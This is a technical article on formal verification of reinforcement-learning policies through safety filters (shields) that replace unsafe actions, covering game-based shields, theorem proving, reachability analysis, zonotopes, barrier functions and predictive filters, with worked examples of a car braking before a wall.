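# Formal Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies by Replacing Unsafe Actions

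## How an agent's actions are checked and replaced

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have used the method to play chess and Go, to race drones, and to control cars, robot arms and power systems, mostly in simulation. Mistakes made while learning are harmless in a board game, but in a car they can cause a crash.

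One remedy is to put a filter, also called a shield, safeguard or safety layer, between the agent and its environment. The filter checks each action before it takes effect and, if it cannot prove the action safe, carries out a different one. The proof comes from formal verification, a family of methods that prove mathematically, rather than by testing, that a system obeys a stated rule. The filter checks actions from the first step of training, when the agent still acts more or less at random, and continues to do so after deployment.

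### Learning from reward

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment then moves to a next state, s′, and returns a numerical reward, r. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that has to reach the door of a room. Its reward is positive when it gets closer to the door and negative when it hits an obstacle. This exchange is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy,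 2024) treats as a simplification of the general case, where observations reveal only part of the world.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and it is now usually a neural network. Many policies are probabilistic, which means they produce a distribution for a given state and the agent draws its action from it. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

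Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divide the algorithms for this search into two families. One family, value-based methods, estimates expected returns. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. An agent that knows the best policy's Q-function can act well by picking the action with the highest value in each state. The algorithm learns Q from experience by comparing its old estimate, Q(s, a), with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is better informed because it includes the reward r that the agent actually received. The difference between the two is the temporal-difference error, and each update reduces it a little.

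Policy search optimizes the policy directly. A policy-gradient method estimates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the expected return, then adjusts all the parameters to increase it. This makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Most current algorithms also use a value estimate. In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the critic's estimates guide the direction in which the actor's parameters change.

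All of these updates use learning tuples, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learn only from tuples that the agent has collected since its last update. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN) and soft actor-critic (SAC), can reuse tuples from the entire training run, including those from much older versions of the policy. The distinction matters when a filter changes actions, because the executed action then does not come from the current policy.

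*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learning agent must balance exploration, trying new actions to gain information, with exploitation, using the best actions known so far. Agents usually explore by choosing some actions at random, and those actions can be unsafe. Krasowski says this is why researchers train agents for physical machines mainly in simulators, which never fully match the real world.

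Agents often do not learn to be safe during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test in which an agent has to cross a slippery grid to a goal without sliding into lava. Without a filter, the agent settled on a reasonable reward but kept ending up in the lava throughout training. A reward averaged over many attempts can be high even when some of them end badly.

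### Proving a policy safe, or checking each action

An engineer can verify a policy after training by proving that the network outputs a safe action in every state the system could be in. This is hard because a neural network is a complicated nonlinear function. One technique that Krasowski describes converts the network into a decision tree and passes the tree to a standard logic solver. For many machines, listing the states is a larger obstacle. For a self-driving car, somebody would have to write down every traffic situation that could occur, verify the policy in each, and start again after any further training. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add that analysing the result of learning is appropriate only where the learning phase itself is not safety-critical.

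Checking actions at run time reduces verification to the much smaller problem of deciding whether an action is safe in the system's current state. The policy can change after every step without invalidating the safety proof, because the proof does not refer to the policy. For the same reason, the choice of learning algorithm hardly matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) count this among the practical advantages of their method, since a learner's inner workings may be too complex to analyse even when the safety part of the problem is manageable. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) likewise places the filter outside the learning update, so the user can choose any learning algorithm.

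The proof covers the policy and the filter together, so the policy alone may be as dangerous as before. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways of scoring a proposed action that the filter has corrected. Under both, the trained policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the filter has to keep running after training ends. It also has to finish its computation within each control cycle, which for a drone can be a small fraction of a second.

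Safety also does not guarantee competence. Fulton and Platzer trained a simulated car to follow another by braking, accelerating, or holding the current relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each learned policy from all of the roughly 12,800 starting states in which a safe policy existed. The policy from ordinary Q-learning crashed from 10,492 of them. The policy that had learned with run-time checks never crashed, as the proof guaranteed, but from 12,375 starting states it braked so much that it lost the car in front. It followed steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning. The learner was very simple, so these results are weak evidence about how well filtered agents can perform in general.

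### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

Most work called "safe reinforcement learning" does not prove that the agent is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by how strong an assurance of safety they give.

Soft constraints make safety part of what the agent optimises. The designer subtracts something from the reward for each violation, or adds a limit on violations as a constraint of the optimisation problem. The agent can still try any action, so it will usually break safety rules early in training and less often later. Krasowski and colleagues list several ways this can fail. A hand-written reward can miss a detail, and the agent then collects the reward by unsafe means. Even with a correct reward, the agent may act unsafely in states unlike those it trained on. Where safety and speed conflict, the agent will trade some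 of one for some of the other, because it maximises a sum of the two. Soft methods need no model of the system, which makes them a sensible choice where a violation does little damage.

A probabilistic guarantee bounds the chance of a violation. It fits cases where engineers must estimate the system's behaviour from data, or where disturbances such as gusts of wind have no firm upper limit. Violations can still occur. In the lava experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, filters with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 allowed a small number of accidents.

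A hard guarantee is a proof that no violation can occur if the model's assumptions hold. Krasowski compares hard guarantees with soft constraints and probabilistic guarantees using a car that has to reach a goal while another vehicle crosses its path. Under soft constraints, the car takes the direct route and clips the other vehicle. With a probabilistic guarantee, it avoids the region where the other vehicle is likely to be. With a hard guarantee, it slows down, lets the other vehicle go first, and arrives later than in the other two cases. Hard guarantees typically reduce efficiency in this way because the car has to allow for everything the other vehicle could do, including things it almost certainly will not do.

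Hard guarantees require a conformant model, one whose predicted outcomes include everything the real system can do. The model may be crude, which often makes the proof easier, but it must predict too many outcomes rather than too few. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing filters typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics that is seldom available in practice. The safety rule may also need to be weakened, because no filter can prevent another driver from ramming a stationary car. Practitioners therefore often prove legal or passive safety, under which unavoidable accidents caused by others do not count as violations.

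### The safety function and the admissible actions

Krasowski and colleagues give the filter a compact mathematical form. Let the safe states be all states that satisfy the safety rule. The safety function φ(s, a) returns 1 if the verification method has proved that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The admissible actions in a state are those that the function accepts:

A_φ(s) = { a : φ(s, a) = 1 }

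By design, the safety function may reject harmless actions but must never accept a dangerous one. A value of 0 therefore means only that the action was not proved safe. With a coarse model, the function will reject many harmless actions. The admissible set lies inside the set of truly safe actions, and the gap between the two measures how cautious the verification is. In an extreme case, a filter that accepts only full braking satisfies the definition but leaves the agent nothing to learn.

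Alshiekh and colleagues require their filters to have two properties, correctness and minimum interference, and prove that they have both. The second proof shows that a filter blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the engineer's model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action would be certain to prevent. A blocked action may still have been harmless in the real environment, but the filter could not have allowed it and remained correct without more information about that environment.

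There are three ways to use the admissible set. Replacement swaps an inadmissible action for an admissible one, either a random draw from the set or a fixed fallback such as full braking. Projection changes an inadmissible action to the nearest admissible one. Masking restricts the policy beforehand so that it can only choose admissible actions.

Safety over a whole run follows from a condition on single steps. Suppose that every admissible action, whatever the disturbances do, leads only to states that are themselves safe and in which at least one action is again admissible. Suppose also that the system starts in such a state. Then no violation ever occurs, and the proof is a plain induction:

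1. At the start the state is safe and has an admissible action.
2. If this holds at step t, the filter can always carry out an admissible action. It passes on the agent's proposal if that is admissible and otherwise uses a substitute, which exists by assumption.
3. By the condition on admissible actions, the state at step t + 1 is then safe and has an admissible action too. So the statement holds at every step.

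If the run has a fixed end, the last state only has to be safe, because no action follows it. The safety argument holds regardless of the reward, the quality of the policy or how the substitute is chosen from the admissible set. A random choice from that set is as safe as full braking, so engineers can choose the substitute based on learning and performance.

The condition on single steps may look circular, since which actions are admissible now depends on which will be admissible next. A common solution is a control invariant set, a set of states from each of which some action keeps the system inside the set. If all states in the set are safe, the filter can accept an action whenever every possible next state lies in the set. Alternatively, the filter can predict several steps ahead at run time, until the prediction reaches a state where the system can safely remain indefinitely, such as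 a standstill. Finding control invariant sets for real machines takes the most effort.

### Why the next state is not enough

A filter must block any action that leads to a state from which an accident can no longer be prevented. Looking only one step ahead, and blocking an action only if it leads directly to an accident, fails for any system with momentum or delay. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The controller has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

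Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and compute the filter from the rules and a rough model of the tank. The filter forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that follows from the rules but isn't written into them. Although one more second of inflow would be harmless at that level, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, and in the model any level above 99 litres is too full.

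The same effect occurs with a continuous action. Suppose a car is 12 m from a wall and drives straight towards it at 8 m/s. Every 0.5 s the agent chooses an acceleration a between −4 and 4 m/s², which stays constant until the next choice. The car must not run into the wall, but to keep the numbers simple, it may stop exactly at the wall. Full braking from speed v stops the car in v²/8 metres.

After one step, the car's speed is 8 + 0.5a m/s and it has covered 4 + 0.125a metres, so 8 − 0.125a metres remain. A filter that checked only the next state would accept every action, because even at full acceleration the car is still 7.5 m from the wall. But it is then travelling at 10 m/s and needs 12.5 m to stop. Even with full braking from that moment, it hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s.

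The right test is whether the car can still stop after the step:

(8 + 0.5a)²/8 ≤ 8 − 0.125a

Multiplying out the left side gives 8 + a + 0.03125a², and the inequality reduces to a(1.125 + 0.03125a) ≤ 0, which holds for a between −36 and 0. Within the car's limits, the admissible actions are therefore accelerations from −4 to 0 m/s².

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after the step (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Admissible |
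|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 | yes |
| −2 | 7 | 8.25 | 6.13 | yes |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | yes, with nothing to spare |
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.88 | 9.03 | no |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 | no |

The set of admissible actions changes from state to state. If the agent chooses 0, the car will be 8 m from the wall at the next step, still moving at 8 m/s. Repeating the calculation there leaves −4 as the only admissible action, and the same is true at each later step until the car stops at the wall.

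In this example the control invariant set is all states where the distance d is at least v²/8. Full braking keeps the car in this set. One step of braking turns v into v − 2 and d into d − 0.5v + 0.5, while the stopping distance goes from v²/8 to v²/8 − 0.5v + 0.5. Both distances change by the same amount, so a car that could stop before the step can still stop after it. (Below 2 m/s the car comes to rest within the step.) The starting state is in the set, since 12 is more than 8, so by the induction argument every later state is too. Fulton and Platzer use a test of the same form in their car-following model, where the follower may close in only if the gap after one control period will still cover the distance it needs to cancel the new closing speed.

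The example also shows that the safety proof depends on the model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3.5 m/s² instead of 4. Stopping from 8 m/s then takes 9.1 m. The action a = 0, which the filter proved safe, leaves only 8 m for stopping, so the car collides at nearly 3 m/s. The model was not conformant because it overestimated the brakes, although the algebra was correct. An engineer who is unsure about the road would put the weaker brakes into the model and accept a smaller admissible set.

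### How the field developed

*Follow the STARs* (2025) traces the idea of a filter back to the run-time monitoring of computer programs and the formal supervision of feedback controllers. Researchers in reinforcement learning began discussing risk in the 1990s, and safety filters based on control theory followed in the early 2010s. Akametalu and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, built on work from 2012 that treated disturbances as an opponent and computed the region in which the controller can always keep the system safe. The learner may take any action inside this region, but a safe control takes over at its edge. A cautious bound on the disturbances makes the region small, while an optimistic bound makes the safety guarantee false. They therefore estimated the disturbances from flight data and shrank the region during flight whenever measurements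 came too close to the limits of the estimate. They tested the method on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using a deliberately bad model. A standard filter let the vehicle hit the ground twice, while the new one detected the mismatch and moved the vehicle back to the states it rated safest.

Computer scientists approached the problem through logic. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted an earlier proposal for shields, which enforce rules on a running system, to learning agents. They expressed the rules in temporal logic and defined the shield as the winning strategy in a game against the environment. Fulton and Platzer used theorem proving instead. They proved a model of the car and its controller safe with a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof. They then derived two formulas from the verified model, one to test every action at run time and another to test whether the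 world still behaves as the model predicts. These lines of work used different vocabularies until Krasowski and colleagues brought them under one scheme in a 2023 journal survey. Their database search returned 620 papers, of which 47 offered hard guarantees during both training and deployment. They sorted these 47 into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement was the most common, with applications from drones and cars to computing networks.

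## Computing which actions can be proved safe

Every method for computing the safety function φ(s, a) must identify the states from which later actions can still keep the system safe. The methods differ mainly in how they represent those states. A finite list is enough for a valve or a board game, and a single inequality is enough for a car on a straight road. A drone in gusty wind may need a geometric shape that encloses many states. The representation determines what an engineer must know in advance, how much a computer can work out before the agent starts, and how fast the computation grows with the size of the system.

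### Finite systems: solving a game

If a model with finitely many states can describe the safety-relevant part of a system, a computer can find every action that is safe under that model. Alshiekh and colleagues do this in four steps.

1. The engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, and a standard algorithm translates it into an automaton. This is a small machine that reads the run step by step and moves to an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. It supplies the memory that some rules need, such as the number of seconds since a valve last switched.
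2. The engineer builds an abstraction, a second automaton that lists which observations can follow which actions. Like any conformant model, it must not exclude a sequence that can occur.
3. The computer combines the two automata into a game, in which each game state is a pair with one state from each. In every round the environment chooses an observation and the system chooses an action. The environment wins if the run ever breaks the rule.
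4. The computer finds the winning region W, the set of game states from which the system can avoid an error forever. It starts with all states except the error state, deletes every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.

The admissible actions follow directly:

λ(g, o) = { a : δ(g, o, a) ∈ W }

Here g is the current game state, o is the latest observation, and δ gives the next game state. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same construction. The construction works only for rules whose violation can be seen after finitely many steps, such as "never overflow". It doesn't work for "eventually reach the door", because a robot that hasn't reached the door after finitely many steps might still reach it later.

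A corridor of four cells is small enough to solve by hand. Cells 3 and 4 are hot, and a robot may spend at most two steps in a row on hot cells. It can move left, stay or move right. Cell 3 slopes towards cell 4, so a robot that tries to stay on cell 3 may roll onto cell 4. The automaton for the rule counts consecutive hot steps, and a game state is a pair of cell and count. A robot that starts in cell 1 can reach five such pairs before any error:

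| Cell, count | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 1 |
| 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 2 or 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| 3, 2 | 2, 0 | error | error |
| 4, 2 | error | error | error |

The first round of deletion removes the last row, where every action leads to a third hot step. The second round removes nothing, because each of the four remaining states has an action that always leads to one of those four. In state (3, 1), moving right leads to the deleted state and staying might lead there too, so only moving left is admissible. The filter therefore lets the robot step onto cell 3 but makes it turn back at once, and never lets it enter cell 4, although the rule allows two steps on hot cells.

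For the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a game with 602 states. The system wins the game if the real tank does something that the abstraction excludes, since the proof covers only environments that match the abstraction.

At run time the filter only has to look up the current game state. The main difficulty is the number of states, because the game multiplies the states of the rule by the states of the abstraction, and each further variable multiplies them again. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small discrete state spaces, and add that the computation needed for checking also grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

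Parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the rule add nothing to the computation. Alshiekh and colleagues showed this with Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has to pick up divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from screen images, but the filter needed only the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which it read from the simulator. The agent scored as well as it did without the filter and never broke the two rules about surfacing.

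The other experiments were similarly small. On a desktop computer, the filter took 2 seconds to compute for a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, and 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. The filter for a simulated car that had to drive around a block without touching the walls also took 2 seconds, and the one for the water tank took less than one. The filtered car never crashed, while the unfiltered one was still crashing at the end of training. In all four tasks, the filtered agents also tended to learn faster. However, the grid experiments used an exact model of the environment, which engineers seldom have, and none of the four tasks tested how large a game the method can solve.

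A finite game can include continuous quantities such as speed only if they are first divided into intervals. Recent work on shields addresses richer rules. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) concerns a temporal logic whose basic statements can be formulas about numbers instead of plain true-or-false propositions, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) concerns rules that contain parameters.

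### Proving a formula for all states at once

Theorem proving handles continuous quantities by reasoning with symbols, so a single proof covers infinitely many states. The method of Fulton and Platzer uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's separate decisions with continuous physical motion. The safety claim has the form

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

This formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, and the controller's choice (ctrl) and the physical motion (plant) then alternate any number of times, every state the system can reach is safe. By design, the controller describes all the choices allowed in each state, and the agent has to find a good one among them.

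Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a vehicle that must not hit a fixed obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, B the strongest braking, T the time between decisions and ε a margin for errors in the measured positions. The controller may choose acceleration a if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

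Dividing by 2B turns the right side into the distance the vehicle covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop. For the car 12 m from a wall at 8 m/s, with brakes of 4 m/s² and half a second between decisions, the test without a margin accepts every acceleration below 0. This matches the earlier calculation, except that the strict inequality excludes stopping exactly at the wall. A margin of half a metre lowers the limit to about −0.45 m/s², so the car has to start braking gently at once.

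The proof needs a loop invariant, a formula J that stays true throughout the run. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks that init implies J, that J implies safe, and that one round of control and motion starting from a state in J always ends in J. For the vehicle, J is the condition that full braking still stops it in time. The same induction underlies every control invariant set, but here it is carried out with symbols instead of lists of states. If the manufacturer fits different brakes, the engineer only changes the value of B.

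Fulton and Platzer's two run-time tests come from the proved formula. The controller monitor serves as the safety function φ: it accepts a proposed action only if the verified controller could have chosen it in the present state. The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and returns true only if the verified model can explain what happened. For a car that can either accelerate at rate A or coast, the model monitor accepts a transition of duration t in two cases:

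- the car accelerated, its speed rose from v to v + At, and its position moved from p to p + vt + At²/2
- the car coasted, its speed stayed at v, and its position moved from p to p + vt

Any other outcome shows that the world differs from the model. In a real car, sensor noise alone would make the measurements violate these equations, so a usable model has to include bounds on the noise.

When the model monitor fails, the safety proof no longer applies, and Fulton and Platzer let the agent choose any action. They tested this in their car-following simulation by occasionally shifting the relative position of the cars by 2 units, which the model did not allow for. Knowledge from the disproved model still helped the agent avoid crashes. With a 5 per cent chance of a shift, the policy trained for 100,000 steps with the monitors crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary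 Q-learning. At a perturbation level of 50 per cent, the number of crashes rose to 41, or 34 when the agent was rewarded for returning to states that the model describes.

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the guarantee by starting with several models. For example, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or weave, and each possibility has its own model and proof. The filter accepts an action only if it is safe under every model that the observations have not yet ruled out. The admissible set grows as models are ruled out, and one version of the algorithm favours actions whose outcomes will distinguish between the remaining models. If one of the initial models is accurate, the system never enters an unsafe state.

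They tested this in the car-following task with an unknown factor that changed how strongly the cars accelerated relative to each other. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The new method also earned more reward. However, it requires every state to have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models. Such an action may not exist if there are many models and they differ greatly.

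### From formulas to camera images

So far the filter has received exact positions and speeds, usually from a simulator. Hunt and colleagues gave both the agent and the filter only images. Before training the agent, they trained a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety. They needed only one picture of each object and one background, and generated training images by pasting the objects in random places. During reinforcement learning, this detector passes the positions to the controller monitor, which tests the agent's action. If the action fails, the filter picks a replacement at random from the admissible actions. The agent still learns from the whole image, so the detector doesn't need to recognise objects that affect only the reward.

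The experiments compared the filtered agent with the standard algorithm PPO on four tasks, using medians over at least four runs. The filtered agent took no unsafe action in any of them.

| Task | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with filter | Unsafe actions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 |
| Follow another car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 |
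| Clear up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 |

In the last task, the reward gives the agent an incentive to break the rule, because hitting an obstacle makes new messes appear and the agent earns reward for clearing them up. The filter prevents this without changing the reward. Both agents performed poorly on the last two tasks, so the small differences in reward there mean little.

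The proof assumes that the detector locates every relevant object to within a known error ε, but the method does not prove this. The assumption is plausible in simple two-dimensional games whose objects always look the same, but much less plausible for a street camera at night. A single missed pedestrian would invalidate the guarantee, even if the prover had checked the formula correctly. Hunt and colleagues suggest testing the detectors against deliberately misleading images as a next step.

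With theorem proving, checking an action at run time takes little computation, because the check only evaluates a formula. Most of the work comes earlier, when somebody has to write the model and find an invariant. The algorithms used at this stage to decide formulas about real numbers slow down drastically as the number of variables grows.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes the need to guess an invariant. It solves a game over continuous states, with the controller on one side and the disturbance on the other. Let l(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the state is unsafe. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does its best to keep the margin large and the disturbance does its worst. In discrete time it satisfies

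V(s) = min { l(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w)) }

where w is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The computer begins with V = l and applies the right side again and again until the values settle. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest control invariant set that the model permits, and an action is admissible if V stays at or above 0 under the worst disturbance. For the car and the wall, the border of this set is the curve d = v²/8, which the computer finds without anyone supplying the formula for the stopping distance.

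The result is as permissive as the model allows, apart from numerical error, and the safe region can have any shape. However, the computer has to store V on a grid that covers the whole state space. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 values and one with four needs 100 million. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six state variables (two for position, two for velocity, the tilt angle and its rate of change), so it would need a trillion values. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four dimensions, unless the system has special structure.

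Moving obstacles add to the difficulty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection Using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski et al., 2023) points out that each unsafe region requires its own backward computation. This is acceptable for fixed obstacles such as laboratory walls, but hardly for moving vehicles in traffic.

### Enclosing the next states in a set

Set-based reachability does without the grid. It starts from the current state, computes a set that encloses everything that could happen next, and checks whether the whole set is safe. A common choice of shape is the zonotope, a centre c plus a number of line segments, or generators, that stretch it in different directions:

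Z = { c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ : each βᵢ between −1 and 1 }

The generators are the columns of a matrix G. In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram and more give a polygon with more sides. Suppose that the control invariant set has flat sides, so that it consists of all states with Cs ≤ q, where each row of C and q describes one side. Then the zonotope lies entirely inside if and only if

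Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

with 1 a vector of ones and |CG| the matrix of absolute values. The first term shows where the centre lies relative to each side, and the second adds the furthest that the generators can reach towards that side. The test is exact, and it takes only a few matrix multiplications instead of a search over all possible disturbances.

The car and the wall give a two-dimensional case. The state is (d, v), the distance to the wall and the speed towards it. After half a second with acceleration a,

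d′ = d − 0.5v − 0.125a + w₁
v′ = v + 0.5a + w₂

where the disturbances w₁ and w₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the car may roll backwards. As the control invariant set, take the states with d ≥ 0, v ≤ 8 and d ≥ 2v. Braking at 4 m/s² keeps the car in this set despite the disturbances. The three sides correspond to the rows (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) of C, with q = (0, 8, 0). The generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so |CG|1 = (0.1, 0.1, 0.3).

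Let the car be 12 m from the wall at 5 m/s. The first two sides cause no trouble for any action, and the third decides:

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Centre (d′, v′) | Third row of Cc | After adding 0.3 | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (9.75, 4) | −1.75 | −1.45 | yes |
| −0.5 | (9.56, 4.75) | −0.06 | 0.24 | no |
| 0 | (9.5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.8 | no |

At −0.5 m/s² the centre of the zonotope lies inside the set, but a corner lies outside, so some disturbances would take the car across the border. Repeating the calculation for a general acceleration a gives a limit of about −0.71 m/s².

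Krasowski and colleagues use this test for a pendulum and for a drone in a vertical plane. They compute a control invariant set beforehand and convert it into a shape with flat sides. According to their survey, the computation needed for set-based reachability grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for most shapes. The conversion is the bottleneck, since it requires too much computation for systems with many state variables.

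Testing one action at a time does not reveal the shape of the admissible set. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore compute the reachable set for all actions together. They treat the action as an additional state variable that stays constant, and use polynomial zonotopes, whose formula may contain products of the factors and which can therefore have curved and dented outlines. The factors that describe the action also appear in the formula for the reachable states, so the condition "stay out of the obstacle" turns into a condition on the action. In their two-input example, an action with factors α₁ and α₂ is admissible if it satisfies at least one of two inequalities, one for each side of the obstacle. One of them is

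2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3

The proposed action (0.3, 0) gives a left-hand side of about 0.72 and fails both this inequality and the other one, while (−0.5, 0) gives about −1.11 and passes. Since an action needs to satisfy only one of the two inequalities, the admissible set can split into separate pieces, such as one for passing the obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. To cover the moments between decisions, the method repeats the analysis for consecutive short time intervals and requires the action to pass in all of them.

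The filter ran on a real model car about half a metre long. The car planned 2 seconds ahead, and its onboard processor took 0.14 seconds on average to find the closest safe action. The car moves 7 cm in that time at its top speed of 0.5 m/s. The agent drove the car into an obstacle without the filter, but went round it and reached the goal with the filter on. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, the agent collided in 10 without the filter and in none with it, and the filter also helped it reach its goal more often. The agents had trained without the filter, so these results only cover its use after training.

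Part of this computation can be done in advance by dividing the state space into regions and storing a reachable set for each. The number of regions again grows exponentially with the dimension, but symmetry can reduce it. A car's dynamics don't depend on its position or heading, so the regions only have to cover the remaining variables, such as speed.

### Barrier functions and predictive filters

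A control barrier function replaces the set by a single function h(s), which is at least 0 inside a chosen safe set and negative outside. The method usually assumes that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a, where ṡ is the rate at which the state changes. An action is admissible if

∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a constant k times h. The system may therefore approach the border quickly while far away, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer and may not cross it.

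For the car and the wall, h = d − v²/8 works, and the constraint becomes −v − va/4 ≥ −k(d − v²/8). At 12 m and 8 m/s, k = 1 allows accelerations up to −2 m/s², k = 2 allows them up to 0, and k = 5 allows every acceleration the car can produce. All three values of k are safe if the filter checks continuously. But this car holds each acceleration for half a second, and holding full acceleration that long from this state makes a crash unavoidable. A filter that works in steps needs a smaller k or a discrete-time version of the constraint.

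The check takes very little computation because it is linear in the action. Finding h is harder, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation required can grow exponentially with the dimension. Kochdumper and colleagues add that barrier functions often exclude many safe states, and that action limits, measurement errors and moving obstacles are difficult to include.

A predictive filter needs only a small set M that is known to be safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. It accepts an action if it can find a plan that begins with this action and ends in M. For a plan of L steps the constraints are:

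- s(0) is the current state and a(0) is the proposed action
- s(k + 1) = f(s(k), a(k)), with every a(k) within the machine's limits, for k = 0, …, L − 1
- s(k) is safe for k = 1, …, L − 1
- s(L) lies in M

If the filter finds no plan at a later step, it continues with the previous plan, which leads into M. The plan length L affects which actions are admissible. The car at 8 m/s needs four steps of full braking to stop, so full braking is the only admissible action with L = 4. With L = 5, the filter recovers the whole range from −4 to 0 m/s².

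The filter needs only a small set M, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. The constraints above also assume an exact model. Handling disturbances requires a robust version, which for fast machines usually means using a linear model, according to Krasowski and colleagues. They also know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee when obstacles move, since a vehicle that has stopped safely may no longer be safe when another vehicle arrives.

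### Why the admissible set comes out too small

All of these methods can reject safe actions, and their approximation errors add up. In the zonotope example, with the car 12 m from the wall at 5 m/s, the car's whole range of accelerations is safe. Even after half a second of full acceleration, the car can brake and stop about 2 m short of the wall under the worst disturbances. Yet the filter accepts only accelerations from −4 to about −0.71 m/s², which is 41 per cent of the range. Without disturbances it would still accept only 44 per cent. Most of the loss therefore comes from the shape of the set, whose straight side d = 2v lies far inside the true border, the curve d = v²/8. A set with more sides would follow the curve more closely, but each check would be slower.

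Predicting further ahead makes the filter more cautious. If the same disturbances act for four steps, the speed is uncertain by 0.4 m/s and the distance by 0.7 m, and the filter must treat every combination as possible. Each step may also add error because curved motion is enclosed in a simpler shape. In their traffic experiments, Kochdumper and colleagues counter this by including a feedback controller in the prediction, which steers the car back towards the planned path and keeps the set of possible states small.

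Considering too few plans has a similar effect. If the car must keep one steering angle for the whole prediction, the filter may find no safe plan, even when one with two successive angles exists. Kochdumper and colleagues found that even two segments with different inputs noticeably enlarged the set of states the system could reach, which improved the chances of finding a safe plan.

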